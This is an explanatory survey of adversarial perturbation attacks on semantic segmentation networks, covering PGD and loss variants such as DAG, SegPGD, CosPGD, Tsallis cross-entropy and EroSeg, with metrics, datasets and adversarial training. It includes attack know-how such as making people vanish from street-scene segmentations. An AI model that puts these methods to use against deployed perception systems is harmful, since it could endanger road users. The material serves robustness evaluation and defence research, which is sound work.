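# Adversarial perturbations against image segmentation networks: how they are generated, when they carry over between frames, and how they compare with noise and natural corruptions

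## Segmentation networks, perturbations and how damage is measured

Semantic segmentation assigns one class, such as road, pedestrian or sky, to every pixel of an image. Self-driving cars, robots and medical imaging software rely on neural networks for this task because they must locate objects as well as identify them. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input image that an attacker finds by optimisation to make the network err. A change too faint for a person to notice can still alter most of the network's output. Much the same methods work against other dense prediction tasks, which output a value for every pixel, such as estimating depth or optical flow (the apparent motion of each pixel between two video frames).

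Researchers first found such perturbations in image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, credit the discovery to Szegedy and colleagues, who also noticed that a perturbation computed for one network often fooled others. Attacks on segmentation networks followed in 2017. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017) introduced an algorithm that treats every pixel as a separate target and tries to make all the predictions wrong at once. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, ran standard classifier attacks against eight segmentation architectures. These early results suggested that segmentation networks were more robust than classifiers. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*,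 argue that this belief was mistaken and arose because the attacks were too weak.

### From image to class map

A colour image is an array of numbers, three per pixel, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. A segmentation network turns this array into K numbers for each pixel, one for each of K classes. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function converts the logits u of a pixel into probabilities:

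p_k = exp(u_k) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

Suppose a pixel has logits of 2 for road, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for sky. The probabilities are then 67%, 24% and 9%, and the network outputs road, the class with the highest score. To change the output to pedestrian, an attacker has to raise the pedestrian logit by more than 1 relative to the road logit.

Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, showed how to get such scores from networks designed for classification. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, but the last layers of a classifier normally discard the positions. Shelhamer et al. rewrote those layers as convolutions too, so that the network produced a coarse grid of class scores, and then enlarged the grid to the size of the image by interpolation. In the basic version, the grid points are 32 pixels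 apart and the outlines are rough. Adding scores from earlier, finer layers reduced the spacing to 8 pixels.

Each output pixel depends on a region of the image around it, called its receptive field. One 3×3 filter covers three pixels across, a second 3×3 filter stacked on it covers five, and subsampling between layers widens the region much faster. In the networks that Shelhamer and colleagues adapted, the receptive field was between 355 and 907 pixels across. Its size is partly a design choice. *Semantic Image Segmentation with Deep Convolutional Nets and Fully Connected CRFs* (2014) describes reducing the receptive field of the VGG-16 network from 404 pixels to 308, which also saved computation.

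Pixels near the centre of the receptive field influence the output most. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured an input pixel's influence by the partial derivative of the output with respect to that pixel. In simple stacks of convolutions, this influence falls off from the centre as a Gaussian, because central pixels reach the output by many paths through the layers and pixels at the edge by very few. For n layers of k×k filters with equal weights, the standard deviation of the Gaussian is √(n(k² − 1)/12) pixels. With 20 layers of 3×3 filters, the theoretical field is 41 pixels wide but the standard deviation is only about 3.7. With 80 layers, the width is 161 and the standard deviation 7.3, so the effective field grows far more slowly than the theoretical one. The formula assumes a linear network without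 subsampling. In practice, subsampling widens the effective field, and skip connections, which let signals bypass layers, narrow it.

An attack uses these same derivatives. Since neighbouring receptive fields overlap, altering one colour value shifts the scores of many output pixels, and a pixel can change class even if its own colour stays the same. The overlap also limits the attacker somewhat, because the same perturbed image is used for every output pixel, and a change that misleads one may push its neighbour towards the correct class.

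Transformer networks, the other large family, divide the image into patches and, for each patch, compute a weighted mixture of information from all the others. A change in one corner of the image can therefore, in principle, affect the output anywhere. Recent experiments usually include both families. Matyasko and colleagues, for example, attack the transformer Segmenter and two convolutional models, PSPNet and UPerNet, the latter with a ConvNeXt feature extractor.

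### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write x for the image, y for the correct class map, f for the network and δ for the perturbation. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, state the attacker's problem in this form:

maximise over δ: Σ_a L(f(x + δ)_a, y_a), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and x + δ within [0, 1]

Here a runs over the pixels, and L is a loss, a number that grows as the prediction at a pixel gets worse. The second condition keeps the result a valid image. The attacker wants as many wrong pixels as possible, but uses the loss instead of counting them because the count jumps when a pixel flips between right and wrong and is otherwise constant, so it has no slope for a search to follow. The usual first choice of loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class (about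 0.41 for the road pixel above), though refined losses work better for segmentation.

The budget ε limits the size of δ, as measured by a chosen norm. The l-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single colour value. A budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, or about 3% of the range. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change some values more by changing others less. A full Cityscapes image of 2048 × 1024 pixels has about 6.3 million colour values. An l2 budget of 1 lets the attacker change one of them from its minimum to its maximum, or all of them by about a tenth of a brightness step. Budgets in the two norms are therefore not interchangeable. Most of the segmentation literature uses l-infinity.

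An untargeted attack raises the loss with respect to the true labels to make the network misclassify pixels, whereas a targeted attack lowers the loss with respect to wrong labels that the attacker has chosen. Croce and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained network on everyday scenes. At a budget of just 2/255, perturbations targeting "grass" or "sky" completely altered the class map. There are also universal perturbations, which have to work on many images, and adversarial patches, which confine an unrestricted pattern to a small region.

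The attacker's access to the network matters as much as the perturbation budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and must either query the network or compute the perturbation on a substitute and hope that it transfers, meaning that it still works on the real target. White-box tests therefore assume a better-informed attacker than most deployed systems are likely to face, but they are still the natural way to test what a network can withstand.

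### Projected gradient descent

The standard search procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference method for classifiers. One update reads:

x_(t+1) = Π[ x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x_t, y)) ]

The attacker runs the current image through the network, computes the loss, and propagates it backwards to find how the loss would respond to a small change in each colour value. The weights stay fixed. The sign function keeps only the direction of each response, and every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step α in that direction. If the loss were linear over this step, no other step of the same l-infinity size would raise it more. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget or the valid brightness range back within those limits.

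With a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, a colour value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 rises to 102, 104, 106 and 108 if the gradient stays positive. A fifth step would give 110, which the projection returns to 108. If the sign later reverses, the value moves back down. For an l2 budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its l2 norm instead of taking signs, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation when its l2 norm exceeds the budget. A single sign step of the full budget ε is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is older and weaker than PGD.

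PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst permitted image. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based methods would not do significantly better. But their networks classified handwritten digits and tiny photographs, so the attack had only one label to change per image. For segmentation, the choice of loss makes a large difference. Croce and colleagues report that, on the same network at 12/255, an earlier attack left 56.6% of pixels correct, while their own combination of attacks left 28.1%. Accuracy under an attack is therefore an upper limit on accuracy in the worst case, and a stronger attack could lower it.

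### Pixel accuracy and mean intersection over union

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels to which the network gives the right class. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) starts from each class separately. For class s, let TP be the pixels that the network correctly labels s, FP those it wrongly labels s, and FN the pixels of s that it misses. Then

IoU_s = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

and mIoU is the average of this ratio over the classes.

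Suppose a test set has 10 pixels, 8 of road and 2 of pedestrian, and a network labels them all as road. Pixel accuracy is 80%. Road has 8 true positives and 2 false positives, so its IoU is 8/10. Pedestrian has no true positives, so its IoU is 0. The mIoU is therefore 40%, which means that missing the pedestrian lowers mIoU much more than accuracy. If the network instead labels both pedestrian pixels correctly but also labels two road pixels as pedestrian, accuracy is still 80%, but the IoUs are 6/8 for road and 2/4 for pedestrian, and the mIoU is 62.5%.

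Large classes dominate accuracy in real data too. About three quarters of the labelled pixels that Shelhamer and colleagues used from PASCAL VOC are background. A network that labelled every pixel as background would score roughly 75% in accuracy and, with 21 classes, under 4% in mIoU. Within a class, large objects still count for more in mIoU, since a nearby car covers many more pixels than a distant one. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) therefore added a version that gives small instances more weight. Accuracy and standard mIoU also don't distinguish harmless confusions from dangerous ones.

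Benchmarks add up the true and false positives over the whole test set before computing IoU, so an attacker who perturbs one image at a time cannot directly maximise the damage to mIoU. Networks also differ in their IoU on clean images, so Arnab and colleagues report the ratio of each network's IoU under attack to its IoU on clean images.

### Datasets and adversarial training

Three datasets recur in almost all of this work.

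- Cityscapes consists of street scenes filmed from a car in 50 cities, mostly German, with 5,000 finely labelled images and 19 classes for evaluation. Each of these images is the 20th frame of a 30-frame clip, and the other frames carry no fine labels. Cordts and colleagues deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow.
- PASCAL VOC has 20 object classes plus background. The University of Waikato, which describes the 2012 edition, counts 11,530 training and validation images, with 6,929 segmentations.
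- ADE20K covers about 25,000 indoor and outdoor scenes, and its usual benchmark has 150 classes. When its annotator relabelled 61 images six months later, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, found the same label on only 82.4% of pixels. Clean scores on ADE20K are correspondingly low, near 70% accuracy for the networks that Matyasko and colleagues attack, against about 95% on Cityscapes.

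Some of the networks under test were adversarially trained, meaning they learned from attacked images. Mądry and colleagues define this training as choosing the weights θ that minimise the average worst-case loss, max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y), where δ stays within the budget. In practice, the trainer runs a short PGD attack on each batch of images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the result. This takes a lot of computation for segmentation. Croce and colleagues reduced it by starting from a feature extractor that had already been adversarially trained as a classifier. On PASCAL VOC at 8/255, their network kept 71.7% pixel accuracy, while an earlier adversarially trained model, DDC-AT, fell to 0.0% under the same attacks. On clean images, their network scored 92.7%, slightly below the 93.4% from ordinary training. The 8/255 budget remains a convention, and *Erosion Attack for Adversarial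 Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) uses it on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes.

### Three kinds of test input

An adversarial perturbation is found by a search that uses the network, and the network's score on the perturbed images estimates its worst case within a budget. Random noise is drawn from a fixed distribution, for example an independent change of up to 8/255 in each colour value. Drawing it requires no knowledge of the network, and repeated draws estimate average behaviour. The two can have the same l-infinity size but very different effects. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, even the images on a straight line between two PGD solutions had considerably higher loss than a random point within the same budget.

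A physically motivated corruption, such as synthetic fog or defocus blur, comes from a model of weather, optics or a sensor. It is usually not bounded by ε. Fog can shift a dark pixel by far more than 8/255 while leaving the scene legible to a driver. The corruption's strength is set by a severity level, and its score measures how well the network performs in that condition, provided the model of the condition is realistic. Sensor noise is both random noise and a physically motivated corruption, because it is drawn at random from a distribution that imitates a camera. Cityscapes contains no heavy rain or snow, so testing either on its street scenes requires adding it artificially.

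Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, generated almost 400,000 corrupted images from the three datasets and found that, in most cases, the more accurate models were also more robust. Under adversarial attack, however, Arnab and colleagues had found that PSPNet, the most accurate of their networks on clean PASCAL VOC images, was less robust than a version of DeepLab that processes the image at several scales. The two studies used different networks, so their results do not contradict each other, but they suggest that a robustness ranking from one kind of test may not hold for another.

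## Analysis of the attack loss: which pixels each objective works on

An attack on a segmentation network has to change 100,000 or more pixel labels with a single perturbation. Because the pixels share that perturbation, the attack cannot handle them one at a time like a series of classifier attacks. Each step uses the gradient summed over the pixels, so a larger contribution from one pixel reduces the influence of the others. The loss determines how much each pixel contributes, and the main segmentation attacks differ mostly in this weighting.

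### Why average cross-entropy wastes effort

Croce and colleagues write the gradient of the total loss with respect to the image as

∇ₓ Σ_a L_a = Σ_a Σ_k (∂L_a / ∂u_ak) · ∇ₓ u_ak

where u_ak is the logit of class k at pixel a. The first factor, ∂L_a/∂u_ak, depends only on the loss and on the network's current output at that pixel. The second factor, ∇ₓ u_ak, describes how the logit responds to each colour value in the image, and it belongs to the network. An attacker who changes the loss changes only the first factor.

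Let p be the probability that the network gives to a pixel's correct class, and p_k the probability it gives to any other class k. Cross-entropy is −log p, and its derivative is p − 1 with respect to the correct class's logit and p_k with respect to the logit of class k. With two classes, the gradient over the logits has length √2·(1 − p). With more classes, the length also depends on how the remaining probability is spread, but it lies between 1 − p and √2·(1 − p). A pixel's influence on the attack is therefore close to zero when the network is confidently right about it and greatest when the network is confidently wrong.

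In an example image with two classes and three pixels, a network gives the correct classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.01, so it misclassifies the second and third pixels. Under cross-entropy, the pixels' gradient sizes are proportional to 0.1, 0.6 and 0.99, or about 6%, 36% and 59% of the total. About 94% of the total therefore comes from pixels that the network already misclassifies.

PGD keeps only the sign of the summed gradient, so these proportions can decide the direction of a step. Suppose that raising one colour value would push the first pixel towards an error and the third back towards its correct class, and that both respond equally strongly. The third pixel has about ten times the weight of the first, so the attack lowers the value. This step makes the network more confident in its existing error at the third pixel and moves the first, the only correctly classified pixel,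 away from an error.

The total loss can also rise without any new errors. Lowering the third pixel's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 4.6 to the loss but doesn't change accuracy. Lowering the first pixel's probability from 0.9 to 0.4 adds only 0.8 but produces a new error. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) therefore track the share of misclassified pixels as well as the loss. When they attacked an adversarially trained PSPNet, misclassified pixels accounted for most of the total loss.

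### Attacking only the correct pixels, or only one class

The 2017 attack from *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* already avoided this problem. Its algorithm, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), picks a wrong label y′ for every pixel and minimises the gap between the two logits, summed over the pixels that are still correct:

Σ_(a still correct) [u_a,y − u_a,y′]

The wrong labels come from randomly reshuffling the classes once per image, so all road pixels in an image might have sky as their target. At each iteration, DAG finds the pixels that the network still labels correctly, sums their gradients, rescales the sum so that the largest change to any colour value is half a brightness step, and adds the result to the image. It stops when no pixel is labelled correctly or after 200 iterations. A pixel drops out of the sum when it gets any wrong label, even one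 other than its target y′, and comes back in if it reverts to the correct class.

The derivative of a logit gap is 1 with respect to one logit and −1 with respect to the other, whatever the network's confidence. DAG therefore gives every correct pixel the same weight, including those on which the network is almost certain. In the three-pixel example, DAG works only on the first pixel.

An attacker may also want to hide one kind of object and leave the rest of the scene alone. Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, did this with the people in Cityscapes images. They first built a target class map from the network's own prediction. Each person pixel took the class of the nearest pixel that was not a person, and every other pixel kept its predicted class. They then ran a targeted version of PGD:

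ξ ← Clip_ε { ξ − α · sign(∇ₓ L_CE(f(x + ξ), y_target)) }

where ξ is the perturbation, Clip_ε keeps it within the budget and α is one brightness step. With ε near 10 brightness steps, the attack hid over 85% of person pixels and preserved over 97% of the others. When Fischer and colleagues kept only the part of the perturbation that lay on the people, it still hid most of the person pixels.

Cross-entropy suits this task because the attack minimises it. A pixel that already has its target class with high confidence contributes almost nothing to the gradient, while a person pixel far from its target contributes a lot. If a background pixel drifts from its original class, its gradient grows and the attack works to restore that class. The wasted effort occurs in untargeted attacks, where the loss of an already misclassified pixel can keep rising indefinitely.

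### SegPGD: a weight that changes during the attack

DAG gives pixels that are already wrong no weight at all, so nothing prevents the next step from undoing their errors. Gu and colleagues keep these pixels in the loss but reduce their weight. Their attack, SegPGD, maximises

(1 − λ) · Σ_(correct pixels) L_CE + λ · Σ_(wrong pixels) L_CE

and raises λ with the iteration number t:

λ(t) = (t − 1) / 2T

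where T is the total number of iterations. At the first step, λ is 0 and only correct pixels count. Halfway through, λ is about 1/4 and correct pixels have three times the weight of wrong ones. By the end, λ is close to 1/2 and the loss is nearly ordinary cross-entropy again. Gu and colleagues also tried a logarithmic and an exponential schedule and found all three about equally effective.

Gu and colleagues report that holding λ at 0 throughout works less well, because some misclassified pixels become correct again after a few steps. Other fixed values have a similar weakness, because a low weight on the misclassified pixels lets some of them revert once most of the image is misclassified.

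SegPGD starts at λ = 0 on the assumption that pixels misclassified in the clean image usually stay wrong under a small perturbation. Ignoring them in the first step should therefore lose nothing and let the attack focus on the other pixels. This seems reasonable, and the share of wrong pixels rose faster than with PGD in the paper's experiments, but that does not prove that SegPGD must finish ahead after many steps.

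The weights also have less effect than they appear to, because they multiply gradients of very different sizes. With λ at 1/4, the correct pixel in the example has three times the weight of each of the others but receives only about 16% of the total gradient. The two pixels that are already wrong receive about 32% and 52%.

### CosPGD: a weight from cosine similarity

SegPGD splits the pixels into two groups, and a pixel that crosses the boundary between them changes weight abruptly. With two classes and λ at 0, a fall in p from 0.51 to 0.49 takes a pixel from full weight to none. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replaced this switch with a continuous weight. They multiply each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the network's class probabilities and the correct label, which is written as a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. For segmentation, the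 cosine reduces to

w = p / √(Σ_k p_k²)

In the two-class case, a fall in p from 0.51 to 0.49 lowers this weight only from 0.72 to 0.69.

The weight also depends on how the other classes share the remaining probability. If the correct class has probability 0.4 and a single other class has the remaining 0.6, the pixel is misclassified and its weight is 0.55. If 20 other classes have 0.03 each, the pixel is correct and its weight is 0.95. CosPGD can therefore give correct and misclassified pixels different weights even when their correct-class probability is the same, without a separate test for correctness.

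Agnihotri and colleagues proved that the weight changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in the network's output. They also measured how the image gradient changed over 100 attack iterations against DeepLabV3 on PASCAL VOC. Changes in its size grew under SegPGD but stayed steady under CosPGD, and the gradient reversed direction less often under CosPGD than under SegPGD or PGD. These measurements support the claim that CosPGD's search is more stable. The proof covers only the weight, and a smooth weight doesn't guarantee that the search ends at a better perturbation.

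The published formula places the cosine inside the gradient, so an attack that follows it literally differentiates the weight as well as the loss. With two classes, the product of the cosine and the cross-entropy is largest when p is about 0.4 and falls to zero as p approaches 0. Maximising this product would therefore pull confidently wrong pixels back towards the boundary. An implementation can avoid this by treating the cosine as a constant within each step. The three example pixels then receive about 22%, 75% and 2% of the gradient.

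CosPGD also works for optical flow, where predictions are continuous and the size of the error matters, because it doesn't need to classify each pixel as right or wrong. In a targeted attack, the weight becomes one minus the cosine, which focuses the attack on pixels that are still far from the target. Agnihotri and colleagues used this version against RAFT, an optical flow network, with zero motion everywhere as the target. It brought more pixels close to the target than PGD did and left fewer far from it.

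### Jensen-Shannon and masked cross-entropy

Croce and colleagues proposed two other remedies. The first replaces cross-entropy with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two probability distributions by comparing each with their average. If e_y is the distribution that puts all its probability on the correct class, the loss is

L_JS = ½ · KL(p‖m) + ½ · KL(e_y‖m), with m = (p + e_y)/2

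Here p is the full list of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. L_JS never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), so no single pixel can dominate the total loss.

Its gradient is more important for the attack. The derivation in Croce and colleagues' appendix leads to the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

½ · p · log(1 + 1/p)

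where p is again the probability of the correct class. This multiplier is about 0.35 for a confidently correct pixel and falls to zero as the pixel becomes confidently wrong. Since the cross-entropy gradient itself vanishes at p = 1, the product is small at both ends. With two classes, it is largest when p is about 0.32. The example pixels receive about 16%, 73% and 11% of the total.

The second remedy is masked cross-entropy, which applies the loss only to pixels the network classifies correctly and sets it to zero for the rest. It is equivalent to SegPGD with λ held at 0. Unlike DAG, which weights all correct pixels equally, it gives more weight to those on which the network is unsure. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the mask makes the loss discontinuous, and that pixels may oscillate between right and wrong as they enter and leave the mask.

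Gu and colleagues found that this setting worked poorly, but Croce and colleagues found masked cross-entropy to be the best of five single attacks on pixel accuracy in 11 of 18 cases. The two groups used different search procedures, which may explain part of the disagreement. Croce's group also conjectures that the better loss depends on the budget. Under a large budget, the attack pushes wrong pixels so far past the boundary that they seldom revert, so the loss can safely ignore them. Under a small budget, many pixels stay close to the boundary, and a loss that balances them all should do better. On an adversarially trained UPerNet, the Jensen-Shannon attack was slightly stronger at 4/255 and the masked attack was clearly stronger at 12/255, which fits the conjecture.

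A variant of the masked loss aims to reduce mIoU by lowering an upper limit on it, which an attacker can do one image at a time. A class's IoU is never higher than the share of its pixels that the network labels correctly, since false positives can only lower the IoU. The average of these shares over the classes is therefore an upper limit on mIoU. To lower this limit, Croce and colleagues divide each pixel's masked loss by the number of pixels of its class in the training images. If a dataset has four times as many road pixels as pedestrian pixels, each pedestrian pixel has four times the weight of a road pixel. A low limit guarantees a low mIoU, but an attack that lowers mIoU mainly by adding false positives can leave the limit high.

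### Tsallis cross-entropy: choosing the confidence level

Each of these losses has a built-in preference for certain pixels. Matyasko and colleagues made the preference adjustable in May 2026 with Tsallis cross-entropy, which has a parameter q:

L_q = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

As q approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At q = 0, it is 1 − p, so the attack lowers the average probability of the correct class. For any q below 1, the loss is at most 1/(1 − q).

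To find how it weights the pixels, differentiate with respect to p:

dL_q/dp = −p^(−q) = p^(1−q) · (−1/p)

The last factor, −1/p, is the derivative of ordinary cross-entropy. Tsallis cross-entropy therefore multiplies each pixel's usual gradient by p^(1−q). By the chain rule, the same factor multiplies the gradient with respect to the logits. At q = −1, the multiplier is p², which is 0.81 for a pixel with p = 0.9 but 0.0001 for a pixel with p = 0.01.

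The ordinary gradient is proportional to 1 − p in the two-class case, so the gradient of L_q has a size proportional to

p^(1−q) · (1 − p)

This is zero at p = 0 and at p = 1, with a single peak between them. To locate the peak, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero:

(1 − q)/p − 1/(1 − p) = 0, which gives p* = (1 − q)/(2 − q)

This result is exact for two classes. With more classes, the gradient's size also depends on how the wrong classes divide the remaining probability, and Matyasko and colleagues derive the peak for a lower bound on the gradient. The true size is at most √2 times the expression above, so the formula is still a good guide to which pixels the attack works on most.

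The peak is at p = 0.75 for q = −2, 0.67 for q = −1, 0.5 for q = 0 and 0.33 for q = 0.5. The table gives the three example pixels' shares of the total gradient size, calculated from the formulas with the CosPGD weight held constant.

| Loss | Pixel at 0.9 (correct) | Pixel at 0.4 (wrong) | Pixel at 0.01 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (q = 1) | 6% | 36% | 59% |
| DAG; masked cross-entropy; SegPGD, first step | 100% | 0% | 0% |
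| SegPGD, halfway | 16% | 32% | 52% |
| CosPGD | 22% | 75% | 2% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 16% | 73% | 11% |
| Tsallis, q = 0.5 | 17% | 66% | 17% |
| Tsallis, q = 0 | 26% | 71% | 3% |
| Tsallis, q = −1 | 46% | 54% | 0.1% |
| Tsallis, q = −2 | 65% | 35% | under 0.01% |

All the continuous weightings greatly reduce the effort that goes to the badly misclassified pixel, but a good deal still goes to the pixel at 0.4, which is also misclassified in this two-class image. That effort is not necessarily wasted, since a pixel so close to the boundary could easily revert to the correct class. With 19 or 150 classes, a pixel at 0.4 may well be classified correctly.

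Matyasko and colleagues first ran the attack with q fixed and found no value that was best everywhere. Against adversarially trained networks on PASCAL VOC and ADE20K, accuracy fell most with q = 0.5 at a budget of 4/255, q = 0 at 8/255 and q = −1 at 12/255. At larger budgets, it was thus more effective to focus on more confident pixels, presumably because a larger change can flip them. This agrees with Croce and colleagues' results, in which the Jensen-Shannon loss also did best at the smallest budget. The gradient of that loss peaks at almost the same confidence as with q = 0.5. The pattern did not extend to Cityscapes, where the network was different and the budgets were 1/255 or less. There, q = −2 was best at the smallest budget and q = −1 at the larger ones.

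Matyasko and colleagues avoid choosing one value of q by raising it steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack. The early steps concentrate on pixels near p = 0.75, most of which are correct. The peak falls to 0.67 a third of the way through and to 0.5 after two thirds, then drops quickly until the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy at the end. Like SegPGD's schedule, this gives wrong pixels more weight in the final steps, when reversion is a greater risk than wasted effort. They chose the endpoints by comparing six schedules on validation images, and used the one with the best average rank unchanged in all their later tests.

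The formulas show exactly how much each pixel's output contributes to a step, but the step's effect also depends on how the logits respond to the image. A pixel with half of the total gradient size may have little effect if its logits barely respond to small colour changes, or if its neighbours push the same colour values in the opposite direction. With any weighting, PGD may still end at a poor local maximum.

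The results for fixed q show that this limitation matters in practice. Matyasko and colleagues ran the attack with several values of q and combined the runs by keeping the most damaging result for each image. On PASCAL VOC at 12/255, the best single q left 31.5% of pixels correct, and the combination left 27.2%. The combination was stronger in every setting they tested, so even the best single loss had missed more damaging perturbations within the same budget. They conclude that different values of q expose different vulnerable pixels. But the selection for accuracy is made per image, so it directly shows only that the most damaging q varies between images.

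### EroSeg: starting from the uncertain pixels

In January 2026, *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* introduced EroSeg, an attack that seems to work in the opposite order. It starts with correctly classified pixels on which the network is unsure, then moves on to more confident ones. The rationale is that a segmentation network uses a pixel's surroundings to correct local errors, which makes a confident region hard to attack directly. If the uncertain pixels are misclassified first, they provide misleading context, and the confident pixels should be easier to change.

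At each step, EroSeg applies cross-entropy only to pixels that are still correct and whose confidence, the highest class probability, is below a threshold τ. The threshold starts at 0.8 and rises according to

τ_t = 1 − 0.2 · e^(−0.8t)

The threshold therefore rises from 0.8 to 0.91 at step 1, 0.96 at step 2 and about 0.996 at step 5. By then, the loss excludes only pixels on which the network is almost certain. In the three-pixel example, the first pixel is just above the initial threshold but below the threshold for step 1, so it receives all of the effort from the first update.

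EroSeg also weights object pixels by 0.7 and background pixels by 0.3. In a preliminary test, attacking only the objects was more effective than attacking the whole image. The metric probably contributed to this result, since the background is only one of the 21 classes averaged in the mIoU.

Another preliminary test compared attacks on correctly classified pixels with a confidence of 1 to attacks on less confident ones. Attacking the fully confident pixels had very little effect, which the paper takes as evidence that they are stable. But the cross-entropy gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the confidence, so these pixels gave the attack almost no gradient, however fragile they were. A loss based on the logit gap, like DAG's, would have been a fairer test.

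EroSeg and the Tsallis sweep conflict less than their descriptions suggest. Given two correctly classified pixels with confidence 0.55 and 0.95, EroSeg's first update includes only the first. Tsallis cross-entropy at q = −2 also gives the less confident pixel more weight, by about 1.7 to 1, because the factor 1 − p still reduces the gradient of very confident pixels. Both attacks give confidently wrong pixels little or no weight at the start. Their schedules run in opposite directions, but EroSeg's threshold includes nearly all correct pixels within five steps, while Matyasko and colleagues spread their sweep over 300 steps.

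The two differ more clearly late in the attack, when the Tsallis loss includes misclassified pixels again and EroSeg still leaves them out. In a long attack, EroSeg's misclassified pixels should therefore be more likely to revert to the correct class, although this may matter little in the short attacks it was designed for. Nobody appears to have compared the two directly. The EroSeg experiments include PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD, a 2025 attack that concentrates on object regions and boundaries, but no Jensen-Shannon, masked or Tsallis loss.

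In those experiments, on PASCAL VOC at 8/255, EroSeg produced a lower mIoU than all four rival attacks at every attack length from 3 to 50 iterations, against both DeepLabV3 and PSPNet. It brought mIoU below 5% by the seventh iteration and below 3% by the tenth. These results support EroSeg as a fast attack, but they do not show that errors spread through the context in the way the paper proposes, because the loss has no term for a pixel's position or neighbours and its threshold depends only on confidence. Excluding wrong pixels could by itself explain much of the advantage over PGD.

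EroSeg is mainly meant to supply images for adversarial training, where every extra attack step adds computation. In the paper's experiments, DeepLabV3 and PSPNet were trained on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes with images from each of the five attacks, then tested against PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, an older method from image classification. Networks trained on EroSeg images had an average mIoU under attack of 30.9% with three-step images and 34.0% with seven-step images. The paper compares these figures with the averages for the four rival methods, 28.7% and 31.5%. The best rival, RP-PGD, reached 29.8% and 32.7%, so EroSeg's gain over it was just over one percentage point in each case.

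The gain held for both networks and both datasets, and it did not lower scores on clean images relative to PGD training. On PASCAL VOC, DeepLabV3 scored 73.5% on clean images after three-step training, 71.8% after PGD training and 76.2% after ordinary training. Croce and colleagues, by contrast, tried their own new losses in adversarial training and found no improvement over cross-entropy.

The test attacks were short, with at most 20 PGD steps. Going from 10 to 20 steps lowered the same DeepLabV3's mIoU from 34.6% to 21.6%, so a longer attack would probably lower it further. Gu and colleagues had earlier used 100 iterations to bring an adversarially trained PSPNet's mIoU on Cityscapes near zero.

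## Search procedures: steps, budgets and smallest perturbations

After choosing a loss, an attacker searches for a permitted image that makes that loss as high as possible. Two searches with the same loss and budget can produce very different images.

### What each part of PGD does

An image with only two colour values is enough to show how PGD works. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes to these values, in brightness steps, with a budget of 8, and suppose that the loss is

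L = δ₁ + 4δ₂ − ½δ₂²

The gradient is (1, 4 − δ₂). The loss always rises with δ₁ but peaks at δ₂ = 4, so the best permitted perturbation is (8, 4), with a loss of 16.

The attacker starts from the clean image with a step size of 6. The gradient there is (1, 4), so both values rise and the perturbation becomes (6, 6), with a loss of 12. The gradient is now (1, −2), and the next step leads to (12, 0). The projection cuts the 12 back to 8, giving (8, 0) and a loss of 8. The loss falls because the step is too long and carries δ₂ back past its peak. Further steps alternate between (8, 6) and (8, 0), with losses of 14 and 8, and never reach 16.

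A step size of 1 would reach the maximum, but only after eight steps, so the step size has to suit the number of steps available. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation*, the supplement to the study by Croce and colleagues, describes a small grid search for the step size of SegPGD and CosPGD. The chosen step sizes were about a fifth of the budget at 4/255 and about a sixth at 8/255. For each image, the attack also kept the point with the highest loss instead of the last point, in case it was alternating between points and ended on one with a lower loss.

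More steps usually strengthen an attack, up to a limit. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, attacked a DDC-AT network on Cityscapes with a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255. PGD reduced mIoU to 28.7% with six steps and to 14.3% with 120. In Croce's supplement, a stronger attack on a different network improved substantially between 50 and 300 steps, but increasing the steps to 500 lowered accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points more.

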